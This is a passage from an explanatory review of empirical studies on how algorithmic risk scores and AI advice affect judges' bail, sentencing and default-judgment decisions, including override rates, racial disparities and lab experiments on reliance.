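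The results fit this account, but they also fit others. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature and they thought they should, or because it was less trouble than giving a reason on the phone. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. She cites judges in New York City who routinely said that they released people only because the law forced them to, and a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that recommendations can also increase blame, since advice to detain makes leniency riskier for the person who chooses it.

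### Overrides and race

Albright's main estimates don't show whether the recommendation helped black and white defendants equally, because she uses race only as a control variable. Criminal Legal News reports that a 2019 study found judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants when the defendant was black than when the defendant was white. Stevenson told the magazine that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for black defendants.

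If that is right, a recommendation that treats everyone alike can still create a racial gap. Suppose judges give lenient bail to 30 in 100 moderate-risk defendants of each race. A new recommendation raises this to 50 for white defendants but only 40 for black defendants, because judges override it more often for them. Both groups now get lenient bail more often, but there is a 10-point gap between them.

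A difference in override rates doesn't prove bias, though. Kentucky's moderate band ran from 6 points to 13. If more of the black defendants in that band had scores near 13, judges could treat equal scores alike and still override more recommendations for black defendants. A fair test must compare people with the same score and similar charges. Evidence of this quality is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review of 21 articles that found little sign that risk tools affect racial groups differently, but also found few good studies.

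### Measuring whether overrides add information

An override can be a good decision, because the judge may have information that the tool lacks, such as the promise from Pruitt's sister. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops a way to test how often this happens, using 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool gave each person two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

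Judges overrode the advice to detain in 54% of those cases and the advice to release in 12% of the others. But they did not ignore it, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice switched from release to detention. The score also changes from 5 to 6 there, so this figure mixes the two effects that Albright separated.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Counting how many people misbehaved after an override would not show whether the override was wise, because a judge might simply prefer to release more people than the tool's designers did. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 people, and 12 of them (15%) miss court or get arrested. The researchers rank the same 100 people by score and estimate how many of the safest 80 would have misbehaved if released. If the estimate is 10 (12.5%), the judge chooses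 whom to release less well than the algorithm does. A judge who wanted a different release rate but agreed with the ranking would release the same people as the algorithm at that rate, so the gap would be zero.

The selective labels problem also applies here, since the algorithm's 80 include some people whom the judge jailed. But the court's rota assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, as in New York, and some judges released nearly all of the low scorers. Suppose judges who released 80% of the algorithm's safest group saw 11.5% of those released misbehave, and judges who released 90% saw 12%. Extending a straight line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 12.5% for the misbehavior rate if the whole group were released.

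The method works only if that line is accurate and judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. Misconduct is all that the law in this city, like New York's, lets them consider.

### Ninety percent did worse

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among the people they released averaged 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing people at random.

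An experienced judge can do worse than a coin flip if she consistently relies on misleading facts. But the margin of error on the 69% is about 28 points, so the true share could be anywhere from two fifths of the judges to nearly all of them. The 90% is more precise, with a margin of about 12 points. Even so, the better 10% is only about six of the 62 judges, and the true number could be anywhere from none to about 14.

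The main result held up under several changes of method. At least 87% of judges still did worse when the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that. The result also held when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so the judges were not trading minor misconduct for serious crime. But it depends heavily on the random assignment, without which the records are compatible with any share of judges doing worse, from 0% to 98%.

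The researchers calculate that releasing everybody would have given a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people whom judges actually released. But these rates are per person released, and releasing everybody would have led to more incidents. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 defendants went on to commit misconduct, compared with about 15 if everyone had been released.

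### What the better judges did differently

The better judges had override rates similar to those of the other judges, and did not differ much in years of experience, sex, race or political party. Only a background in law enforcement predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, with a margin of error of about 23 points. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half, so the differences were not just luck.

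Angelova and colleagues could not measure individual judges precisely, so they had to define the better group loosely for these comparisons. They counted a judge as "high-skill" if the estimated probability of that judge doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. A judge with an 85% chance of being worse would qualify, so the group is broader than the 10% in the headline result.

Both groups treated the facts in the score in much the same way but differed over facts the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, neither of which predicted misconduct very well. They were easier on people charged with violence against an adult and people a pretrial officer had flagged as a danger to others, although these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving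 less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and money.

The weaker judges also reacted more strongly after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Angelova and colleagues see this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that judges might also fear blame, if a shocking case makes the public watch lenient judges more closely.

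The better judges also required money bail less often and more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of these judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from knowing whom to release. A court that wanted to copy them would need to know which explanation was right, but the method can't separate the two explanations.

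According to these estimates, a rule against overrides would have reduced misconduct in this city on average, but it would also have stopped the few judges whose overrides helped. Those judges are hard to identify in advance because their backgrounds are of little use in predicting skill, and even a few hundred cases give only a rough idea of it.

### Decisions before an election

Judges who face voters have a particular reason to fear a visible mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges running for re-election in competitive partisan races. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk people, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so the additional detentions did little to improve safety.

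This was another difference-in-differences study, and its results would be misleading if the cases changed around elections, for example because police made different arrests. Angelova and colleagues therefore also tracked defendants' scores, the share facing felony charges and the number of charges around elections.

The result fits Albright's account of blame, because if a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice a month before the vote, an opponent can use the release in a campaign advertisement. It also shows that judges can follow the algorithm more closely without using it well, since these judges followed it when it protected them from blame and then stopped.

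### Small averages and large effects

In 2019, Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of what happened when courts and other agencies used risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the odds ratio was 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. Because an odds ratio compares odds, the change in percentage depends on the starting rate. If 50 in 100 people would go to jail without a tool, a ratio of 0.63 means about 39 would with one. If only 10 would go without a tool, 6 or 7 would with one. At a ratio of 0.85, reoffending would fall from 30 in 100 to about 27.

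Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, although 11 fewer people in jail out of every 100 would matter a good deal to a county. A bigger concern is that the tools may not have caused the reductions. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Places often adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, as Kentucky did, so in a simple comparison the effects of the whole effort look like effects of the tool.

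Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. They give weight to the Dane County trial, which found no significant improvement in accuracy. Their conclusion seems right as a summary of the average effect, but Albright's 30% to 40% and the 14-point drop in the mid-Atlantic city are not modest.

The findings conflict partly because they are reported in different units. Albright's 30% to 40% is a relative increase from a low base, equal to about 5 or 6 more people in every 100 near the line. The rest of the conflict comes from which cases are averaged. If advice to detain lowers release by 14 points, but only for the 16% of people who receive it, release falls by about 2 points across all cases. If the tool also persuades judges to release a few people they would have jailed, the overall rate may not change, as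 happened with cash bail in Dane County.

In Kentucky, the recommendation covered nine in ten cases, was always lenient, and differed from what judges had mostly been doing. The average effect there was 15 points, more than twice the effect at the line. The average effect therefore depends heavily on how often recommendations differ from what judges already do, and on whether the differences all go in the same direction. A court can check both before adopting a tool by scoring last year's cases and comparing the recommendations with the rulings. If they agree in 95 of 100 cases, getting judges to follow the tool can change at most five of those rulings.

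## Finding out whether risk scores shift sentences

Sentencing is harder to evaluate than bail, partly because judges must punish fairly and deter other people as well as prevent crime. An evaluation can leave out some of these goals, a problem known as omitted payoffs.

Some theories of sentencing give risk only a limited role. Garrett (2019) calls Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism" the most influential hybrid theory. Under it, the punishment an offender deserves sets the maximum sentence, and the judge may consider his risk of reoffending only below that maximum. If Pruitt's bicycle theft deserves at most six months, a high risk score can justify a longer sentence only up to six months. So a judge who gives the same sentence to two people with different scores may still have considered the scores.

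Sentences also vary in kind as well as length, which can make averages misleading. Suppose five thieves would each get 2 months in jail and five would each get 12, an average of 7. If a tool leads the judge to put the first five on probation instead, the average among those still going to jail rises to 12 months, although nobody's sentence got longer. Researchers avoid this problem by counting probation as zero months in jail.

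Reoffending is also harder to measure, because someone in prison can't burgle a house. A count of new offences that starts at sentencing reflects the crimes that prison prevented, but one that starts at release does not.

### Virginia's two tools

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its Sentencing Commission built a risk score to choose them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies what happened when courts across the state began using the score on 1 July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac describe it as the first study to compare outcomes when judges have risk scores at sentencing with outcomes when they rely on their discretion alone.

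The nonviolent tool covers people with no violent convictions who are convicted of a drug, theft or fraud felony and for whom the state's guidelines recommend jail or prison. It adds up points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 for five or more previous incarcerations. If the total is below a cut-off, a box on the cover sheet marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked. This means that probation is recommended instead of jail, or probation or a short jail term instead of prison. Judges may ignore the guidelines but must explain why in writing, unless the box is ticked and they choose the lighter sentence.

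The sex-offence tool, which Virginia introduced a year earlier, can only make sentencing recommendations harsher. It raises the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on which of three cut-offs the score reaches, so a range that ended at 10 years could end at 40.

Lawyers can respond to these sheets too, because they can see the risk score while negotiating pleas. Juries set the sentence in about 2% of felony convictions and judges alone try about 10%. The rest are guilty pleas, often with a sentence the lawyers have already negotiated. An effect attributed to judges in Virginia therefore includes any effect on prosecutors' offers.

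### The jump at the cut-off

Like Albright in Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just above and just below a cut-off. Those just above the nonviolent cut-off, who narrowly missed the tick, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

That percentage depends partly on the unit used to measure sentences. Some sentences are zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers used a similar function, the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is defined at zero. With this function, a move from probation to jail counts as a very large increase. If 6 in 100 people got 12 months instead of nothing and everyone else's sentence stayed the same, the estimated rise would be about 19% with sentences measured in months and about 40% with sentences measured in days. A plain difference in months is easier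 to interpret. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report a difference of 1.75 months, with a margin of error of about 1.6 months, in the online appendix to the published version of the paper. The average sentence was 10.7 months.

Age, race, criminal record and recommended sentence showed no jump at the cut-off, which suggests that staff did not lower the scores of people they wanted to help. A more serious problem is that about 30% of the people who seemed eligible had no score. The Sentencing Commission's staff said this was more common when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence, so the estimate probably describes cases in which the sentence was still undecided.

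Judges followed the tick in only 44% of cases, and they gave the lighter kind of sentence to 16% of people without a tick.

The jump at the cut-off also doesn't show who got a lighter sentence because of the tool and who got a harsher one. Suppose that without the tool, judges would jail 80 of every 100 people on each side of the cut-off.

| Judges' response to the tick | Jailed just below the cut-off | Jailed just above | Total of 200 |
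| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Spare some people who have it | 74 | 80 | 154 |
| Jail more people who lack it | 80 | 86 | 166 |
| Do both | 77 | 83 | 160 |

The last three rows all show a jump of 6 points, but the number of people in jail falls in one, rises in another and stays the same in the third. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how judges sentenced similar people before the tool existed.

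### What adopting the tools changed

Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared sentences before and after each tool was introduced, and subtracted the change among offenders whom neither tool covered. The appendix gives results for the nonviolent tool, based on 64,675 cases between July 2000 and June 2004. The sex-offence figures come from the 2019 version. Its before-and-after comparison for sex offences covers only rape, because Virginia made other changes to the sexual assault guidelines at the same time.

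| Outcome | Just above the cut-off, compared with just below | After adoption, compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonviolent: jail or prison | 6 points more likely | 1.0 point more likely (margin 1.7) |
| Nonviolent: sentence length | 1.75 months longer (margin 1.6) | 0.2 months longer (margin 0.4) |
| Sex offences: jail or prison | 6 points more likely | 5 points less likely (rape only) |
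| Sex offences: sentence length | 34% longer | 24% shorter (rape only) |

The nonviolent tool could only recommend leniency, yet total sentence length did not change. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning. Sentences also changed for people whose scores were not near the cut-off. Virginia kept no scores from before the tool, so Stevenson and Doleac predicted them from the records. Sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of people with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

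For the sex-offence tool, the two columns have opposite signs. A high score lengthened sentences, but most of the effect of adopting the tool must have come from leniency towards people with low scores, for whom it recommended nothing new. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, suggest that a low score gave judges a "second opinion" that would protect the judges if the person reoffended. Several judges had told the researchers much the same. This resembles Albright's account of blame in Kentucky, except that here judges were lenient without a recommendation to be. In sexual assault cases, where Virginia had raised the bottom of the recommended range as well as the top, sentences rose sharply.

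New felony convictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points after the nonviolent tool was introduced, with a margin of about 1.1 points. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of at most 0.3 points, although moving jail time from low scorers to high scorers should reduce crime even if total jail time stays the same. When Stevenson and Doleac counted from release instead, the rise was 1.6 points and statistically significant, but most of the many versions of the analysis they tried showed no clear change.

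These results rule out a large benefit better than a small one. Between 12% and 16% of nonviolent offenders had a new felony conviction within three years, so a gain like the 24.7% in the New York simulation would have been 3 or 4 percentage points, large enough for the study to detect. A realistic gain would have been much smaller. If, in every 100 cases, the tool put 3 high scorers in jail instead of 3 low scorers, and the high scorers were 14 points more likely to reoffend (the gap between the riskiest and safest tenths of offenders in Virginia), it would prevent about 0.4 convictions, which is close to the limit of what the study could detect.

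The score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579, against 0.5 for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a random forest with many more inputs, including race, and reached only 0.591, so the simple points system was not the problem. They suspect the figures are low because these offenders are so similar to one another. A tool that also scored violent offenders would have more easy comparisons to get right.

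### Leniency towards the young

Age is one of the best predictors of crime, but Virginia's judges resisted the score most on age. People under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older people with the same score and recommended sentence, whether or not they had the tick.

Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges' leniency toward young defendants was deliberate. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people are more impulsive and less to blame. If so, omitted payoffs affect age, one of the most important inputs in the score, and simulations that treat this leniency as a forecasting error exaggerate how much a tool could help.

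Researchers can't determine a judge's motives from the records, but Stevenson and Doleac tested one possible explanation for the overrides. If judges overrode the score because they had spotted risks that it missed, their overrides should have tracked the random forest's better-informed predictions, but they did not. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people, which fits mercy better than prediction, since unemployment adds points to the score. However, the random forest used only data from the records, so this comparison could not test whether judges had learned something useful in the courtroom.

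The tool still made things worse for young people. After courts began using it, their chance of jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences became about 12% longer, both relative to older people. A judge can show mercy to a young defendant and still be harsher than she would have been without the score.

### Racial differences in scores and sentences

The score doesn't include race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get the tick than black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier imprisonment, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap. The appendix also shows that black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than other defendants, even with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

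Neither fact means that the tool increased racial disparity, because judges might have sentenced the same way without it. Stevenson and Doleac measured the change and found that black defendants' sentences rose by 0.6 months relative to white defendants', plus or minus about 0.8. So there is no clear evidence of a statewide increase in disparity, though a moderate one is possible.

Stevenson and Doleac found a different pattern among the judges who responded most to the score, the half with the largest jumps at the cut-off. Among these judges, black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants' after the tool arrived. The finding deserves some caution, because a jump measured from one judge's cases is partly chance, and judges who respond to scores may differ from their colleagues in other ways. But it suggests that a statewide average can hide an effect in the courts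 where people actually use the tool.

### Fading use

The jump at the cut-off was largest in the tool's first two years. In most later periods, Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of people recommended for leniency who received it also gradually fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

Part of that drift could come from Virginia raising the cut-off by three points in July 2004, which meant slightly riskier people also got the tick. That can't explain why the jump itself shrank. The effects of training and novelty may have worn off, or judges may have tried the score and found it unhelpful. In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, one judge compared using the score to going to a psychic, and only half said they always or almost always considered it.

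Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see the decline as a reason to worry less about automation bias, in which people accept a tool's wrong advice in cases they would have decided correctly alone. The decline is reasonable evidence that Virginia's judges did not become dependent on the score. It also means that the estimates from 2002 to 2004 probably exaggerate the tool's influence in later years. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in sentences, racial disparities or reoffending after Virginia removed employment and marital status from the score in 2013, as one would expect if few judges still relied on it.

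### If judges had always followed the advice

In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. They reached this result by replacing real sentences with simulated ones. The tick allows either probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison, so they had to decide what "following" it means. The appendix reports several versions of the simulation, two of which leave the sentences of people without a tick unchanged.

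| Simulated sentence for people with a tick | Change in share going to jail or prison | Change for under-23s relative to older people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No jail for anyone | 19 points lower | 12 points higher |
| 12 months in jail for those facing prison, no jail for the rest | 7 points lower | 8 points higher |

The share of defendants sent to jail or prison did not actually fall, so judges' overrides account for the missing reduction. The overrides also protected young defendants from most of the relative increase. If Virginia had banned overrides, it would have had both the reduction and the full relative increase for young defendants.

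The simulated effect on racial disparity depends even more on the definition. If nobody with a tick goes to jail, black defendants' chance of jail or prison rises by 3 percentage points relative to white defendants'. If those facing prison get 12 months, the disparity barely changes. Racial disparities in the score matter more when the difference in punishment between low and high scores is larger.

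Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that strict adherence would also have slightly increased reoffending. That estimate is tentative because of the selective labels problem. It assumes that people whom judges jailed would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

### The Tulane study

A study led by Yi-Jen Ho at Tulane University seems to contradict the finding that the tool had no overall effect. The study covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and theft convictions in Virginia, according to Tulane's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024). A recommendation for alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for theft. It also shortened their jail terms by nearly a month on average.

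These figures measure the effect of the low-risk label, not the effect of adopting the tool. Stevenson and Doleac also found that the label mattered, and their estimate of 1.75 months for people near the cut-off is larger than Ho's average. Low scorers can get lighter sentences because they have the label while other people get heavier ones because they lack it. A headline that AI "cut jail time for low-risk offenders" could therefore be true in a state where total jail time did not fall.

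The studies still disagree about reoffending. Ho reports that about 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for alternative punishment, compared with 25.7% when the judge jailed the person instead. He concludes that following the advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending. But judges choose whom to jail. Suppose 100 people are recommended for alternative punishment, and the judge jails 56 of them because of things she hears in court, such as a relapse the week before. If 14 of those 56 (25%) later reoffend, they might have reoffended just as often on probation, so the figures could look like Ho's even if jail made no difference.

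A comparison at the cut-off is less vulnerable to this problem, because the tick depends on the score, not the judge's impression. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above the cut-off, who went to jail more often and for longer, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. After seven years, the difference was still 6 points. These effects are suspiciously large, since only 6 more people in 100 went to jail, and the results for new convictions were not significant. Still, they don't support the idea that jailing these people made them reoffend more.

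Ho and the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper both found that judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than white defendants whom the tool rated the same, but they found the disparity in different groups. In Ho's study, judges sentenced black and white defendants about equally harshly on the basis of the risk score alone, but more often refused black defendants the recommended leniency. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white offenders and served about a month longer on average. Stevenson and Doleac found that, among people without a tick, black defendants were about 3 percentage points less likely to avoid jail or prison, but they found no significant gap among people with one. Ho's comparison shows how judges applied the advice to each race, but not whether the racial gap was smaller before the advice existed.

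### Sentencing and parole tools elsewhere

Virginia is unusual in having outcome studies, but many other states use risk assessment at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac list 27 states that use it in some form, including Pennsylvania, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. The existence of a tool, or of a law requiring one, does not show what effect the tool has.

Pennsylvania's parole board is an exception. The statistician Richard Berk evaluated its random forest forecasts in 2017 and reported that the mix of people released changed and rearrests fell, while the overall release rate stayed about the same. Virginia's total also stayed flat, but in Pennsylvania the change in who was released appeared to improve safety. One possible reason is that a parole board can give risk more weight than a sentencing judge can, because it decides about people who have already served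 part of their punishment. That is only a guess, since the tools, people and research designs also differed.

Outside the United States, most accounts describe what courts have installed. The Nation (2026) reports that China's "smart courts" digitise records and hold hearings online. The Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* describes transcription in Egypt, and document summaries and classification in Türkiye, none of which recommends a sentence. Malaysia has used a tool that recommends sentences, and China's similar-case systems show judges how other courts ruled. No published study appears to have measured what judges in either country would have decided without these tools.

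China's system would be a good candidate for such a study if courts adopted it at different times. Researchers could compare how much sentences for the same offence varied before and after each court got the system, using courts that did not yet have it as the comparison group. They would need to report average severity as well as variation, because judges who copy one another can become both more consistent and harsher.

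## Testing reliance on AI in simulated cases

Virginia's court records could not show whether a judge who ignored the score had noticed something useful or made a mistake. Researchers can learn more from simulated cases, because they can choose cases with known answers and control when each participant sees the advice. For *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) built a set of parole files in which each criminal record appears four times, attached to a black man, a black woman, a white man and a white woman. If participants refuse parole to one group more often, differences in criminal record can't explain it.

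This control has drawbacks. Each copied file keeps the real person's outcome, even if a 39-year-old woman has been changed to a 24-year-old man, so the "right answer" is partly invented. Participants' decisions have no real consequences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants get the same few relevant facts in every case, while judges also get police reports, victims' statements and clinical opinions. Participants also usually only predict what a defendant will do, as *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out, whereas a judge has to decide what to do about it.

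### How far a score moves a prediction

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people recruited online to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. Each read about 25 real defendants whom courts had released, so the outcomes were known. A random group also saw the estimate of a risk tool with an AUC of 0.67, similar to the tools courts use. Each prediction earned

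score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for misconduct and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% earns 0.91 if the person behaves and 0.51 if not. Participants averaged 0.756 without the tool and 0.786 with it, while the tool alone scored 0.807. The advice therefore closed about three fifths of the gap, and people would have done better still by copying it.

Green and Chen also measured how strongly the tool pulled on people's predictions:

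influence = (aided average − unaided average) / (tool's estimate − unaided average)

If unaided participants put Pruitt's risk at 40%, the tool puts it at 60%, and aided participants put it at 52%, the influence is 12 / 20, or 0.6. The actual average influence was 0.61, so people gave the tool more weight than their own judgment.

When the tool's estimate was higher than the unaided one, the tool's influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it was lower, race made no difference. The gap arose partly because black defendants had more earlier convictions, which participants reacted to even though the tool had already counted them. However, the tool raised predictions by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant when averaged by defendant. The experiment gives a reason to check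 for this bias in court but is weak evidence of its size.

Daish and colleagues tried to counter bias by showing a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias beside its advice. Their 48 participants treated groups more equally with the chart than when deciding without AI, but only marginally more equally than with the advice alone. The researchers had balanced the advice beforehand and generated the bias figures at random, so the result doesn't show that a chart would correct biased advice.

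A second experiment seems to show much less influence. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, had 103 people predict whether each of 50 Broward County defendants would reoffend. After each prediction, participants saw the advice of a program they knew was right 68% of the time, and could revise their answer. They changed only 390 of 5,150 predictions (7.6%).

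But participants already agreed with the program in 3,692 cases. In the other 1,458, they switched to the program's answer 340 times, or 23%. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, so roughly 230 of the 390 changes overall corrected a mistake and 160 introduced one.

The choice of denominator can reverse a finding. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that advice had more effect when it favoured the defendant, because 260 changes were towards "will not reoffend" and 130 were towards "will reoffend". However, participants had far more opportunities to change towards "will not reoffend".

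| Program's prediction | Disagreements before advice | Disagreements after | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 309 | 229 | 26% |
| Will not reoffend | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |

Per disagreement, the harsher advice was more persuasive.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tested whether people would follow the advice more if they were told the outcome after each case or paid for correct answers. Neither made them follow it more, but paying them to follow it did. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect moderate effects.

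### Advice before or after a first judgment

The two experiments also differed in when participants saw the advice: Grgić-Hlača's saw it after committing to an answer, while Green and Chen's saw it alongside the file. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared these two timings directly, using the same scoring rule. They randomly assigned 1,156 people to six conditions and gave each person 40 defendants to assess.

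| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No advice | 0.750 |
| Advice alongside the file | 0.774 |
| Own prediction first, then advice and a chance to revise | 0.782 |
| Advice alongside the file, then the true outcome after each case | 0.751 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 |

The two remaining conditions, an explanation of the score and an answer form with the score already filled in, did about as well as plain advice. Telling people the outcomes backfired because many began to answer 0% or 100%, as if every case were certain.

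Asking for a prediction first worked best, partly because it made people think and apparently also because they had learned from the tool's estimates in earlier cases. Their predictions already averaged 0.772 before they saw the advice for that case. Hanson said that he had learned to guess scores in much the same way in the Dane County trial. The improvement was also measured from a low baseline. About 32% of these defendants committed misconduct, so someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored 0.781, better than the people who saw the advice alongside the file.

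*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of planted AI errors, which neither experiment by Green and Chen included. In the first of its two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants gave their judgment before seeing the AI's assessment, and half gave it afterwards. The wrong assessment made judgments less accurate, particularly when participants saw it before judging.

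Part of that difference is unavoidable, because advice can't affect a judgment already recorded. For a court, the important comparison is between final decisions. Asking a judge for a first judgment probably reduces the harm from wrong advice, but she then has to work through the whole case before getting any help, which removes much of the time saving.

### Judges and a poor defendant

Few of these experiments use judges. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had left high school early or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either included or omitted risk assessment information. When included, this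 information was the same for both defendants, as were all other details of the case. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the estimated chances of jail or prison.

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |
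| Average of the two | 52.7% | 52.8% | +0.1 points |

The overall rate didn't change, so a study that ignored class would have found no effect. Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges first saw poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, and that the risk information led them to treat it as a sign of future crime instead. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately.

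With about 85 judges per version, each 15-point change has a margin of error of about 15 points. The difference between the two changes is more certain, at about 30 points with a margin of about 21. Skeem and colleagues chose a case in which either probation or prison was reasonable, to give judges as much discretion as possible, and warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom with a fuller file. The experiment shows that a score can change which defendants judges treat more harshly, but it can't show which sentences were mistakes, because the case has no correct sentence.

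### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Checks of paperwork are easier to mark as right or wrong. If someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a trial. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond. The court's staff check up to 30,000 of these requests a year against more than a dozen legal requirements, and spend about four minutes on each. Stanford researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to measure how well this review works and whether a language model could help (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*).

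They first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and sues to collect them. Three law students independently checked each case against written guidelines, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority answer counted as correct. In 4% of the cases, a serious defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%. That would mean 600 to 2,400 wrongful judgments a year if the court grants nearly all requests.

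The researchers then built the Default Assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the software finds the relevant pages in the case file, which averages 55 pages, and the model picks out quotations and tables. The software discards any that it can't locate in the original documents. The model then uses the rest to write a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with a short explanation. The reader can click a citation to see the page.

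To test the assistant, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 other law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student was to review 12 cases using the same checklist, with at most ten minutes per case. That would have produced 792 reviews, but the analysis compares only 408, with 204 from each group. Presumably many students did not finish, or the analysis left some reviews out.

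With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and reviewing a requirement took 25.9% less time. The table gives accuracy by requirement. The "approve everything" column shows the accuracy of someone who ticks "Satisfied" every time without reading, which equals the share of reviews in which the requirement was met.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Approve everything | Time saved |
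| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of last payment, within the four-year limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 84% | 34% |
| Proof of the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 30% |
| Proof of the debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 91% | 31% |
| Proof of every later sale of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 18% |
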